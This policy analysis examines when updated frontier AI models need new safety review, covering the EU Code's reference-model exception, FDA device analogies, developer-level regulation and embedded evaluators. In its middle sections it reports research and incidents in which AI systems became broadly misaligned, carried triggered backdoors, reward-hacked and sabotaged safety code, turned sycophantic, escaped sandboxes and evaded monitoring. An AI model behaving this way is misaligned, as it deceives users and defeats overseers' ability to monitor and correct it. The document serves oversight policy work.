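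New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same approach, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois has since adopted largely the same core duties and will require large developers to publish frameworks from January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois does not define "substantial" either.

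Letting developers define "substantially modified" has some merit, because a legislature can't foresee which changes will matter in three years. The definition also binds large developers to some extent, since SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks and to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing them. But a company could define the term as a new pre-training run and still comply while changing the model every week. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what definition they use.

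### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code but loosens it in places. The Code calls for an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" the report. The Code's first exception mentions propensities and affordances, but OpenAI's requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. The second exception applies as long as OpenAI "plan[s]" to release a more capable model within a month. If that plan falls through, as happened when GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, the older model could go without an updated report. The framework is a public summary, so the AI Office's version may be stricter.

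OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", such as when it releases an updated model. Its triggers, like those in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies, are based mainly on increases in a model's abilities. An update that makes a model less honest without changing its abilities might not meet any of them, although Anthropic's trigger for internal models covers misalignment.

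### The safe reference model

The Code's third exception rests on a comparison in Appendix 2, which lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, one risk at a time. For that risk, the developer then needs no independent external evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the status holds for the model as a whole, the developer may also skip the six-month update and the published summary of the Model Report. Siméon Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, calls this notion "a pretty broad ranging clause". Tarn would still have to assess the risks itself and send the AI Office a report.

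Suppose Tarn wants to use the first assistant as the reference for its update, with regard to cyberattacks. The Code usually treats both as versions of one model, but its glossary switches to single versions when developers make comparisons, so this is possible. The first assistant qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
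2. Tarn knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. Tarn has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The update itself must then meet three conditions. Tarn must not foresee any materially different way in which the update could contribute to a cyberattack. The update's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the first assistant's, "within a negligible margin of error". Finally, there must be no known difference between the two, such as in tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably materially increase the risk, and no other reason to suspect such an increase.

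The coding agent would fail against the same reference because it can execute the attacks that the assistant could only describe. A quantised copy of the assistant would probably pass.

Some tolerance in the benchmark condition is unavoidable. If Tarn tested two identical copies of a model on 20 independent benchmarks, the second copy would score higher on about ten of them by chance. Ignoring ties, the chance that it would score higher on none is about one in a million. The Code goes further and lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. It also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which should count against a developer whose tests are noisy.

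### Ten small steps

Differences small enough to tolerate individually can add up over several updates. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 short questions and the first assistant answers 97% of them correctly. Ten successive updates each raise the score by 0.2 percentage points, bringing it to 99%. The standard error of the difference between two neighbouring versions is about 0.8 points at the start, so no single update's effect can be distinguished from noise. The difference between the first and last versions is more than three standard errors.

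If the questions resemble single steps of a longer job, the improvement matters a good deal. By the earlier formula, the success rate for a job of 100 independent steps rises from about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The Code does not clearly prevent Tarn from comparing each version only with the one before. Its first condition on reference models requires a completed assessment and a Model Report, and every version in the chain could have both. Appendix 2.1 does not require external evaluation of the reference model. On this reading, version 1 can serve as the reference for version 2, version 2 for version 3, and so on, so external evaluators may never see version 10.

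The Code's wording gives a reason to reject the chain. When a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2.2 requires the developer to complete all "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, unless it finds another reference within six months. This implies that a version which relied on the shortcut has not completed the full process, and so can't be a reference itself. Tarn could reply that it completed every part that applied to it. The stricter reading seems better because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, but the AI Office should confirm this.

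The chain also has limits even on the lenient reading. Tarn must compare each version's risk with fixed tiers in its own assessment, so a rise from 5% to 37% on a dangerous job should appear there if Tarn tests for it. But the chain lets Tarn avoid a check by anyone else. The simplest fix is to compare each version with the last one that had a full review, including outside evaluators. Google DeepMind already uses the last fully assessed checkpoint this way in its capability checks.

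Another problem is that a model on the market before July 2025 can be a reference without ever having gone through the Code's assessment, provided there are no other grounds for concern. This matters less for the strongest models of late 2026, which would exceed the old scores. It could matter more for small distilled models, which have modest benchmark scores but may behave differently from the reference.

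### Narrow training with wide effects

Using an earlier review for a slightly changed model assumes that small changes have small effects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports an exception. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

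In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a computer security class. The models seem to have generalised from the implied intention behind the code. In another variant, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

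If each example were 500 tokens long, the same training on Tarn's model would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, a five-millionth of the compute used in pre-training and too little to reach any compute threshold. The Code's benchmark condition probably wouldn't flag the change either, because training on insecure code gives a model no new abilities. The condition on known differences could flag it, but only if Tarn had looked for a change in the model's tendencies.

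Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers found it after training models on bad advice in several subjects, and after reinforcement learning. They could undo it by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that the change is shallow and that a developer who finds it can repair it with little extra training.

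These experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how often an ordinary update will go wrong. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) comes closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real RL environments where such cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other tests, and in one it tried to sabotage the code of a safety project 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat prompts made its chat answers look aligned again, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. A quick check of an updated agent should therefore include agentic tasks, even if chat tests are faster.

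### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already seen a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed doubtful plans and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

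Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of real users. But some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

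The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval. A model that flattered people would do well on both. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores developers used to select it, and testing an update in the configuration the developer will deploy, including its memory and tool policies. OpenAI's experience supports both recommendations, since separate tests of each change had missed the combined effect.

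The Code did not yet exist, and if it had, its triggers probably would not have stopped the launch. The update changed a propensity, which is one of the examples in Measure 7.6. However, OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, and a duty that applies only when a developer has grounds for concern does little if the developer hasn't run the test that would provide them. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good, and would announce updates whether or not it expected people to notice them.

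### Can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine companies let outsiders track such changes. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic said which fixed version in its API it had tested. Some of Anthropic's figures still came from other internal versions. None of the nine offered a way to verify that the model answering a request was the model in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months.

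A single rater assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. They measure public disclosure rather than what companies do internally. Still, the gap looks avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the version is identical to the one tested.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the word "material" with three triggers. A significant jump on capability tests, a new dangerous ability or a marked change in refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable shift in the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to components such as the system prompt, filters, tools or inference budget would require a notice within a set time.

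This is clearer than current law, and it covers changes outside the weights. But the second trigger seems too mild. It might well have detected the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI would only have had to document the change. A large unexplained shift in behaviour is a reason to examine the model's answers before release. Abraham and Bucknall concede that developers might optimise a model for the fixed prompts while its behaviour changed on other prompts, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private.

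### Equivalence in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a similar shortcut for decades. Under its 510(k) pathway, it clears a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers often don't need a clinical trial. A newly cleared device can in turn be the predicate for the next, so the pathway does allow the kind of chain that Tarn might build.

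The chains can become very long. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced a metal-on-metal hip implant, which its maker had recalled in 2010, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each link could look reasonable, but the final combination reached patients without a clinical trial.

Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) studied 156 devices that were cleared through the pathway and had a Class I recall, the most serious type, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall of their own. The study is observational, so part of the association may come from some types of device being hazardous whatever their predicate, but it is still good evidence that a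 flaw in a reference can persist in its descendants. A voluntary recall does not by itself bar a device from serving as a predicate.

The Code is better than the 510(k) system on this point because it specifies what developers should do when a reference model loses its status. But it gives them six months, which is a long time to keep a model on the market based on a discredited comparison. The Code's other duties may require faster action if the problem found in the reference model plausibly affects the newer one.

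The FDA's approach to modified medical devices is more useful to copy. Under its guidance, a manufacturer should compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Several small changes can therefore require a new submission together, even if none would alone.

Since December 2022 the FDA has also had explicit power to approve changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. For devices with AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. To guard against drift, Congress allowed only the version cleared before changes under the plan to be a predicate for another device.

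Tarn could use such a plan for routine updates, for example by asking evaluators to approve in advance a quarterly fine-tuning run on recent news. The plan would keep the same tools and filters, limit any change in dangerous capabilities, and include tests for honesty and sycophancy. A new RL environment or data from an abandoned security project would fall outside the plan. If a planned update failed one of the tests, Tarn would need a new review before releasing it.

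The comparison is seriously limited because a glucose monitor has one intended use, so its maker can list the ways a change might affect it, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't. Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one subject can alter its behavior in others. A plan for an AI model therefore can't rely on describing the data and must include broad tests for unexpected effects. The FDA can also judge its shortcuts against many years of recall data, while AI regulators have only a handful of incidents.

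### What shortcuts save

Even so, fully reviewing every update would be a poor use of scarce evaluators. If Tarn updates its assistant once a month and each review takes 20 business days, one team will spend 240 days a year on updates, which is nearly all its working time. If only two of the twelve updates are large enough to need a full review, and each of the others gets a two-day comparison with the last fully reviewed version, the total falls to 60 days. Evaluators could use the other 180 to study a new agent or attack the company's sandboxes, where the incidents of 2026 suggest they would find more problems.

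A rule that treated every change alike would also delay repairs. When OpenAI saw what its April update had done, it first changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier version. If it had needed a month of evaluation before either step, users would have had the flawed model for longer. Developers might also save up small changes for one big release, which would make it harder to find the cause of a problem. The Code avoids most of these problems because a change that lowers risk does not undermine the earlier justification.

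The savings depend on sorting updates correctly, and the developer does the sorting. Tarn could make the sorting more reliable by letting outside evaluators pick two of its ten minor updates at random for a full review. This would bring the total to 96 days, still far below 240. The random reviews would have only a one-in-five chance of catching any given misjudged update, but Tarn would not know in advance which updates the evaluators would check.

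## Should review cover a product line or the whole developer?

However Tarn sorts its updates, it still judges them one at a time, so each could pass while the company's total risk rose. Some dangers also don't come from any update, such as nobody reading the monitoring team's warnings. Review could cover these risks by using a wider unit, either the product line, meaning a family of related releases, or the whole developer, including the staff and systems that control its models.

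### Twelve small risks

Suppose Tarn makes twelve releases in a year and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one release does serious harm is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

A reviewer might reasonably accept a 1% risk for each release without anyone having decided to accept 11.4% for the year. To keep the risk for the whole year at 1%, Tarn would have to hold each release to about 0.08%.

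Releases from one company are rarely independent, because they share weights, data, filters and staff. In the extreme case, a single flaw in the base model causes every failure, so either all twelve releases do harm or none does, and the chance of at least one harmful release in the year is only 1%. In an intermediate case, a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of making all twelve releases harmful, and each release also has a 0.5% chance of a separate harmful fault. The chance of at least one harmful release is then about 6.3%.

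Correlation makes a year with any harmful releases less likely, but such a year has more of them on average, because the expected number is about 0.12 per year in all three cases. In the mixed case, a wide review that fixes the shared flaw lowers the chance of such a year only from 6.3% to 5.8%, but it halves the expected number of harmful releases. Reviewers who examine each release separately might have to find that flaw twelve times, or might miss it twelve times for the same reason.

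Nobody can yet measure a 1% chance of serious harm from a release, so a regulator couldn't enforce a numerical annual limit. Even reviewing a whole developer wouldn't capture the total risk to the public. Ten independent companies like Tarn, with twelve releases each, would together have a 70% chance of causing at least one serious harm in a year. But a developer is the largest unit under a single management, which can find a shared flaw and fix it everywhere.

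### The argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large companies instead of particular models or uses. Ball is a policy researcher who went on to work at the White House, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their argument has five premises:

1. *Training compute is a poor trigger.* In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have escaped California's SB 1047.
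2. *Dangerous capabilities are a poor trigger too.* Experts disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. If a finding of danger brought a company under the law, the company would also have a motive not to look.
3. *Many serious risks are not properties of one model.* A company might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check.
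4. *Rules about uses come too late and reach too far.* A tendency to deceive arises in training, and users can't detect it. Meanwhile, a Texas bill of 2025 would plausibly have required a small business to write an impact assessment before it advertised a job on social media.
5. *Companies change more slowly than models.* Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

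They conclude that a law should cover, for example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing general-purpose AI, and should then examine the company's risky activities as a whole.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the incidents of 2026 support it. OpenAI's agents left login keys in a shared service, and those keys were not a property of either model involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe two models that are safer apart than together. One is a capable autonomous agent without secret biological data, and the other is a weak model that has such data. Reviewers might pass both models if they tested each one alone.

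The fifth premise rests on a comparison between banks and drugs. American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates drugs one by one, because a maker's later actions rarely make a pill riskier once it has left the factory. A model that Tarn hosts is like the bank's product, since Tarn can change its filters or instructions at any time. If Tarn published the weights, the model would be more like the pill, and knowing the company well would not replace a review of the model.

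Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach avoids having to decide when a model is new. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever it called that decision. Tarn would then have to report on its small student model without first deciding whether the student is a version of the assistant. However, the word "substantial" gives the developer about as much discretion as "materially" does in the EU Code. The regular reports at least limit how long a mistaken judgement can go unnoticed.

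Lawmakers can choose what triggers a law separately from what it examines. For example, a law could cover any company that has trained a model above a compute threshold, and then examine the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

### Revenue thresholds and annual audits

California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. A company counts as a frontier developer if it passes a compute threshold. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and providing summaries of risk from internal use, apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

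Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford a compliance department, but a worse one of who is near the frontier. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion and spends it all on one training run before it has any customers. It would easily pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, but it would not count as a large developer under California's law until its revenue reached the threshold. If it kept its model for internal research, that might never happen.

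Tarn could escape both tests. Its pre-training run cost about $60 million in chip time, so salaries and other experiments would have to add another $940 million for the spending test to apply. Its model is also below California's compute threshold, so its revenue makes no difference there. Of the rules compared here, only the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers Tarn.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to evade a spending test by splitting their budget among subsidiaries. But they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, for example with banking's common-control tests, and that attempts would be obvious among so few companies. This seems right for the five to ten American firms they have in mind.

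From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's requirements for safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note. The law thus requires a review of the developer itself. But the auditor may check only whether the company followed its framework, which the company writes. If Tarn grew large enough for the law to apply and promised to test its agents once a year, an auditor could confirm that it had done so without judging whether once a year was enough.

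### What an organisational audit would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding audit. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as dependence on AI.

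They favour auditing whole organisations mainly to avoid what they call "abstraction errors", which arise when someone examines one part of a system and treats the result as covering the whole. Risk comes from software, computing hardware and management together. In Tarn's case, evaluators might show that a monitor catches 99% of an agent's dangerous actions, but that result is worth little if the monitor covers only half the machines the agent runs on, or if nobody is on duty at weekends.

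The proposal includes four assurance levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an organisational audit can currently find problems that an honest developer has missed but can't reliably detect deception.

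Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the 48 listed contributors to this proposal, so it is not a wholly independent second opinion. But contributors did not have to endorse every claim, and the two works address different questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which companies a law should cover, while Brundage and colleagues ask what an examiner should do at those companies.

The auditors would review governance and safety culture thoroughly but periodically, because these change slowly, and would conduct a separate review for each new release or serious incident. Automated checks would track things that change daily, such as an agent's configuration. The auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them failed. For example, if they had approved Tarn's agent on the assumption that its cluster had no internet connection, the approval would end as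 soon as an engineer opened one.

### Which models does a risk report cover?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* moved towards developer-level review in February 2026. Version 2 assessments tracked the progress of individual models, whereas version 3 centres on a periodic risk report covering the company's models together, with separate analyses only for models that stand out.

Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how one document can cover many models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated R&D, the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research until people lost control of it. The section's argument covers "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". If the strongest model can't automate the research, weaker ones presumably can't either, so Anthropic did not need a separate argument for each.

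This works well for a danger that depends mainly on capability, but it would work badly for dishonesty, because a weaker model can be less honest than a stronger one. The argument also excludes any model more capable than the one it names. Anthropic's staff began using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, the same month as the report, so the argument no longer covered the company's most capable system.

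The August report had a similar problem with dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers what it calls the "July 15th models" and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The independent review therefore covered models that were already two generations old.

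The review was still useful because METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, whether the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought they plausibly had, though it accepted that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Without the outside review, readers would have had only Anthropic's view.

Reviewers need confidential material for such a judgement. For the February report, METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the August report, it saw a private version of the report and extensive other data.

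METR had this access during an 11-week study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though such self-ratings are weak evidence. Testing a single release could not have produced these findings, because they concern the pace of work across the whole company. That pace matters for safety because faster research leaves less time between one risk report and a much stronger model.

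But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, because publishing ways to speed up progress would increase the risk METR was studying, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public reads a redacted version.

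A single company's report also gives no basis for comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that addressed this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside all four companies over the same month. The assessment was scheduled by date rather than by release, so no company could choose a convenient time for it.

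### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who only read a risk report depend on the people who wrote it. In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and habits as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation, but the history of the incident supports the argument.

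The early exercises were small. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 had one tester, who found weaknesses in the part of the monitoring system they attacked but could not establish that the rest was sound. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

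The same two organisations, each using one researcher, tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

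The announcement came on 22 October, but the evaluators had examined the system as it stood in July, ten weeks before OpenAI resumed frontier training. The flaws are therefore weak evidence about the safeguards in place at the restart. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access from 15 October. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands. OpenAI followed a month later with four agreements, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

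| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control in training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods |
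| METR at OpenAI | The largest RL run so far, with a further test of monitoring planned | Sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The term "embedded" describes the evaluators' access but doesn't specify what they review. METR examines a single training run at OpenAI, and Transluce examines a set of tests. Of the six arrangements, only METR's work at Anthropic comes close to reviewing the whole developer. A company can therefore keep its promise to host evaluators while most of what it does remains unexamined.

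The publication terms also differ. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they hide, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by thezvi. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

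Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal. That right matters because if Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said, readers at least learn that there was something to confirm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the conditions of the work before it begins.

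Independence is harder to secure than access, because both companies choose their evaluators. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as outside oversight of the developer.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. At a minimum, these would cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and the alignment of models throughout their life. Evaluators could ask for any further information, and a company that refused would have to give a specific reason. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government body. None of the October and November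 agreements clearly meets all of these recommendations, but Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest.

### What a wide review can hide

A review of a whole company can hide evidence about its most dangerous model. Suppose Tarn's coding agent takes a forbidden action in 3% of its tasks and the other products do so in 0.1%. If the agent handles 5% of all tasks, the company average is about 0.25%, a twelfth of the agent's rate. A reader of Tarn's risk report could find that figure reassuring. Reviewers can avoid this by reporting results for each model and basing the verdict on the worst, but they lose some of the savings that made a wide review attractive.

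The developer also decides what to emphasise. Tarn could devote forty pages to biological weapons, where its models are weak, and two to the permissions of its agents. Outside reviewers don't fully correct for this if each takes one chapter, as METR and SecureBio have done with Anthropic's reports. They may find every mistake in their own chapters and never ask about a danger that no chapter covers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors set their own criteria and change the scope when something unexpected comes up.

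Small developers are the hardest problem for a regime that covers only large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They have no very good answer to this beyond large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, but they argue that the largest developers would still pose special risks that require special rules.

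This is a good reason to have developer-level rules, but not to give up the others. Tarn spends far less than $1 billion on computing, yet its agent could be good at breaking into networks. Some duty has to attach to the model itself, through a compute threshold or a regulator's power to designate it. The burden need not be heavy, since Tarn could face tests of the agent's hacking skills without having to admit auditors who interview its board.

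A fairer version of the complaint about dilution is that regulators could lose interest in models once they had companies to supervise. A bank can satisfy its examiners on every procedure and still sell a bad product. The same could happen at Tarn if the auditors found excellent record-keeping but nobody tested the agent on a difficult target.

Reviewing the whole developer helps to establish who is responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, but they concern a pattern of company decisions that might have fallen outside the scope of each of 80 separate reviews of runs or releases.

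### Run or product line?

A product line is wider than a training run and narrower than a developer, so it might be a sensible compromise. The table compares reviewing a product line with reviewing each run, assuming that Tarn spends 20 working days on a full review and two on a quick comparison, and reviews the whole line every quarter.

| | Each training run | The product line |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 working days for Tarn's five runs | About 46 days for the first review |
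| Timeliness | Before and during the run | Up to three months after a problem appears, plus the time the review takes |
| Coverage | Conduct in training, including abandoned runs | Shared flaws and gradual change, but only in models that become products |
| Accountability | The managers in charge of the run | The head of the product, who may not control the base model |
| Ease of evasion | Tarn could change the tasks after approval | Tarn could give a release a new name |

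The 46 days cover one full review of the base model and shared systems, another of the coding agent, and a two-day comparison for each of the other three releases. Reviewers save time by examining the common parts once, but they save less as the products diverge. If all four releases needed full reviews, the total would be 100 days again.

A quarterly review is also slow. If a problem arises at a random time, the next review begins about six and a half weeks later on average. An agent in an RL run can leave its sandbox and attack another company in far less time. Tarn could add event triggers, but they work only if somebody is already watching the run.

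The more serious weakness of product-line review is that it misses systems outside any product line. Tarn's abandoned security tool never became a product, and OpenAI's prototype was never meant to become one. A run-level review would have covered both during training, but it would probably have missed that Tarn later fed the tool's solutions to the assistant, because the tool and the assistant were separate projects. A review of the whole developer could trace the data from one project to the other if someone had kept the records.

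Responsibility is unclear in a product line too. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the managers in charge of a training run are responsible for its safety case. The head of Tarn's assistant may be responsible for everything sold under that name but have no authority over the research division that trained the base model. Only the company's leaders control both the product and the research division, and a board can order them to act.

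A brand name is easy to change. Anthropic openly sells one model under two names with different safeguards, and a less open company could use a second name to start a fresh review history. Defining the product line by its base model would prevent that, but it would leave out a distilled student with new weights, even if Tarn marketed it as the same assistant. A developer could also evade reviews of training runs by restarting from a checkpoint with new tasks, though training records would expose that more readily than they would expose a misleading product name.

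The product line is therefore more useful for organising work than for assigning responsibility. Tarn can keep one file on the base model and reuse it for every release built on that model, as long as each release still gets its own tests. The company should be responsible for assessing risks that don't come from any release, and a quarterly report can't replace someone with the authority to stop a run immediately.
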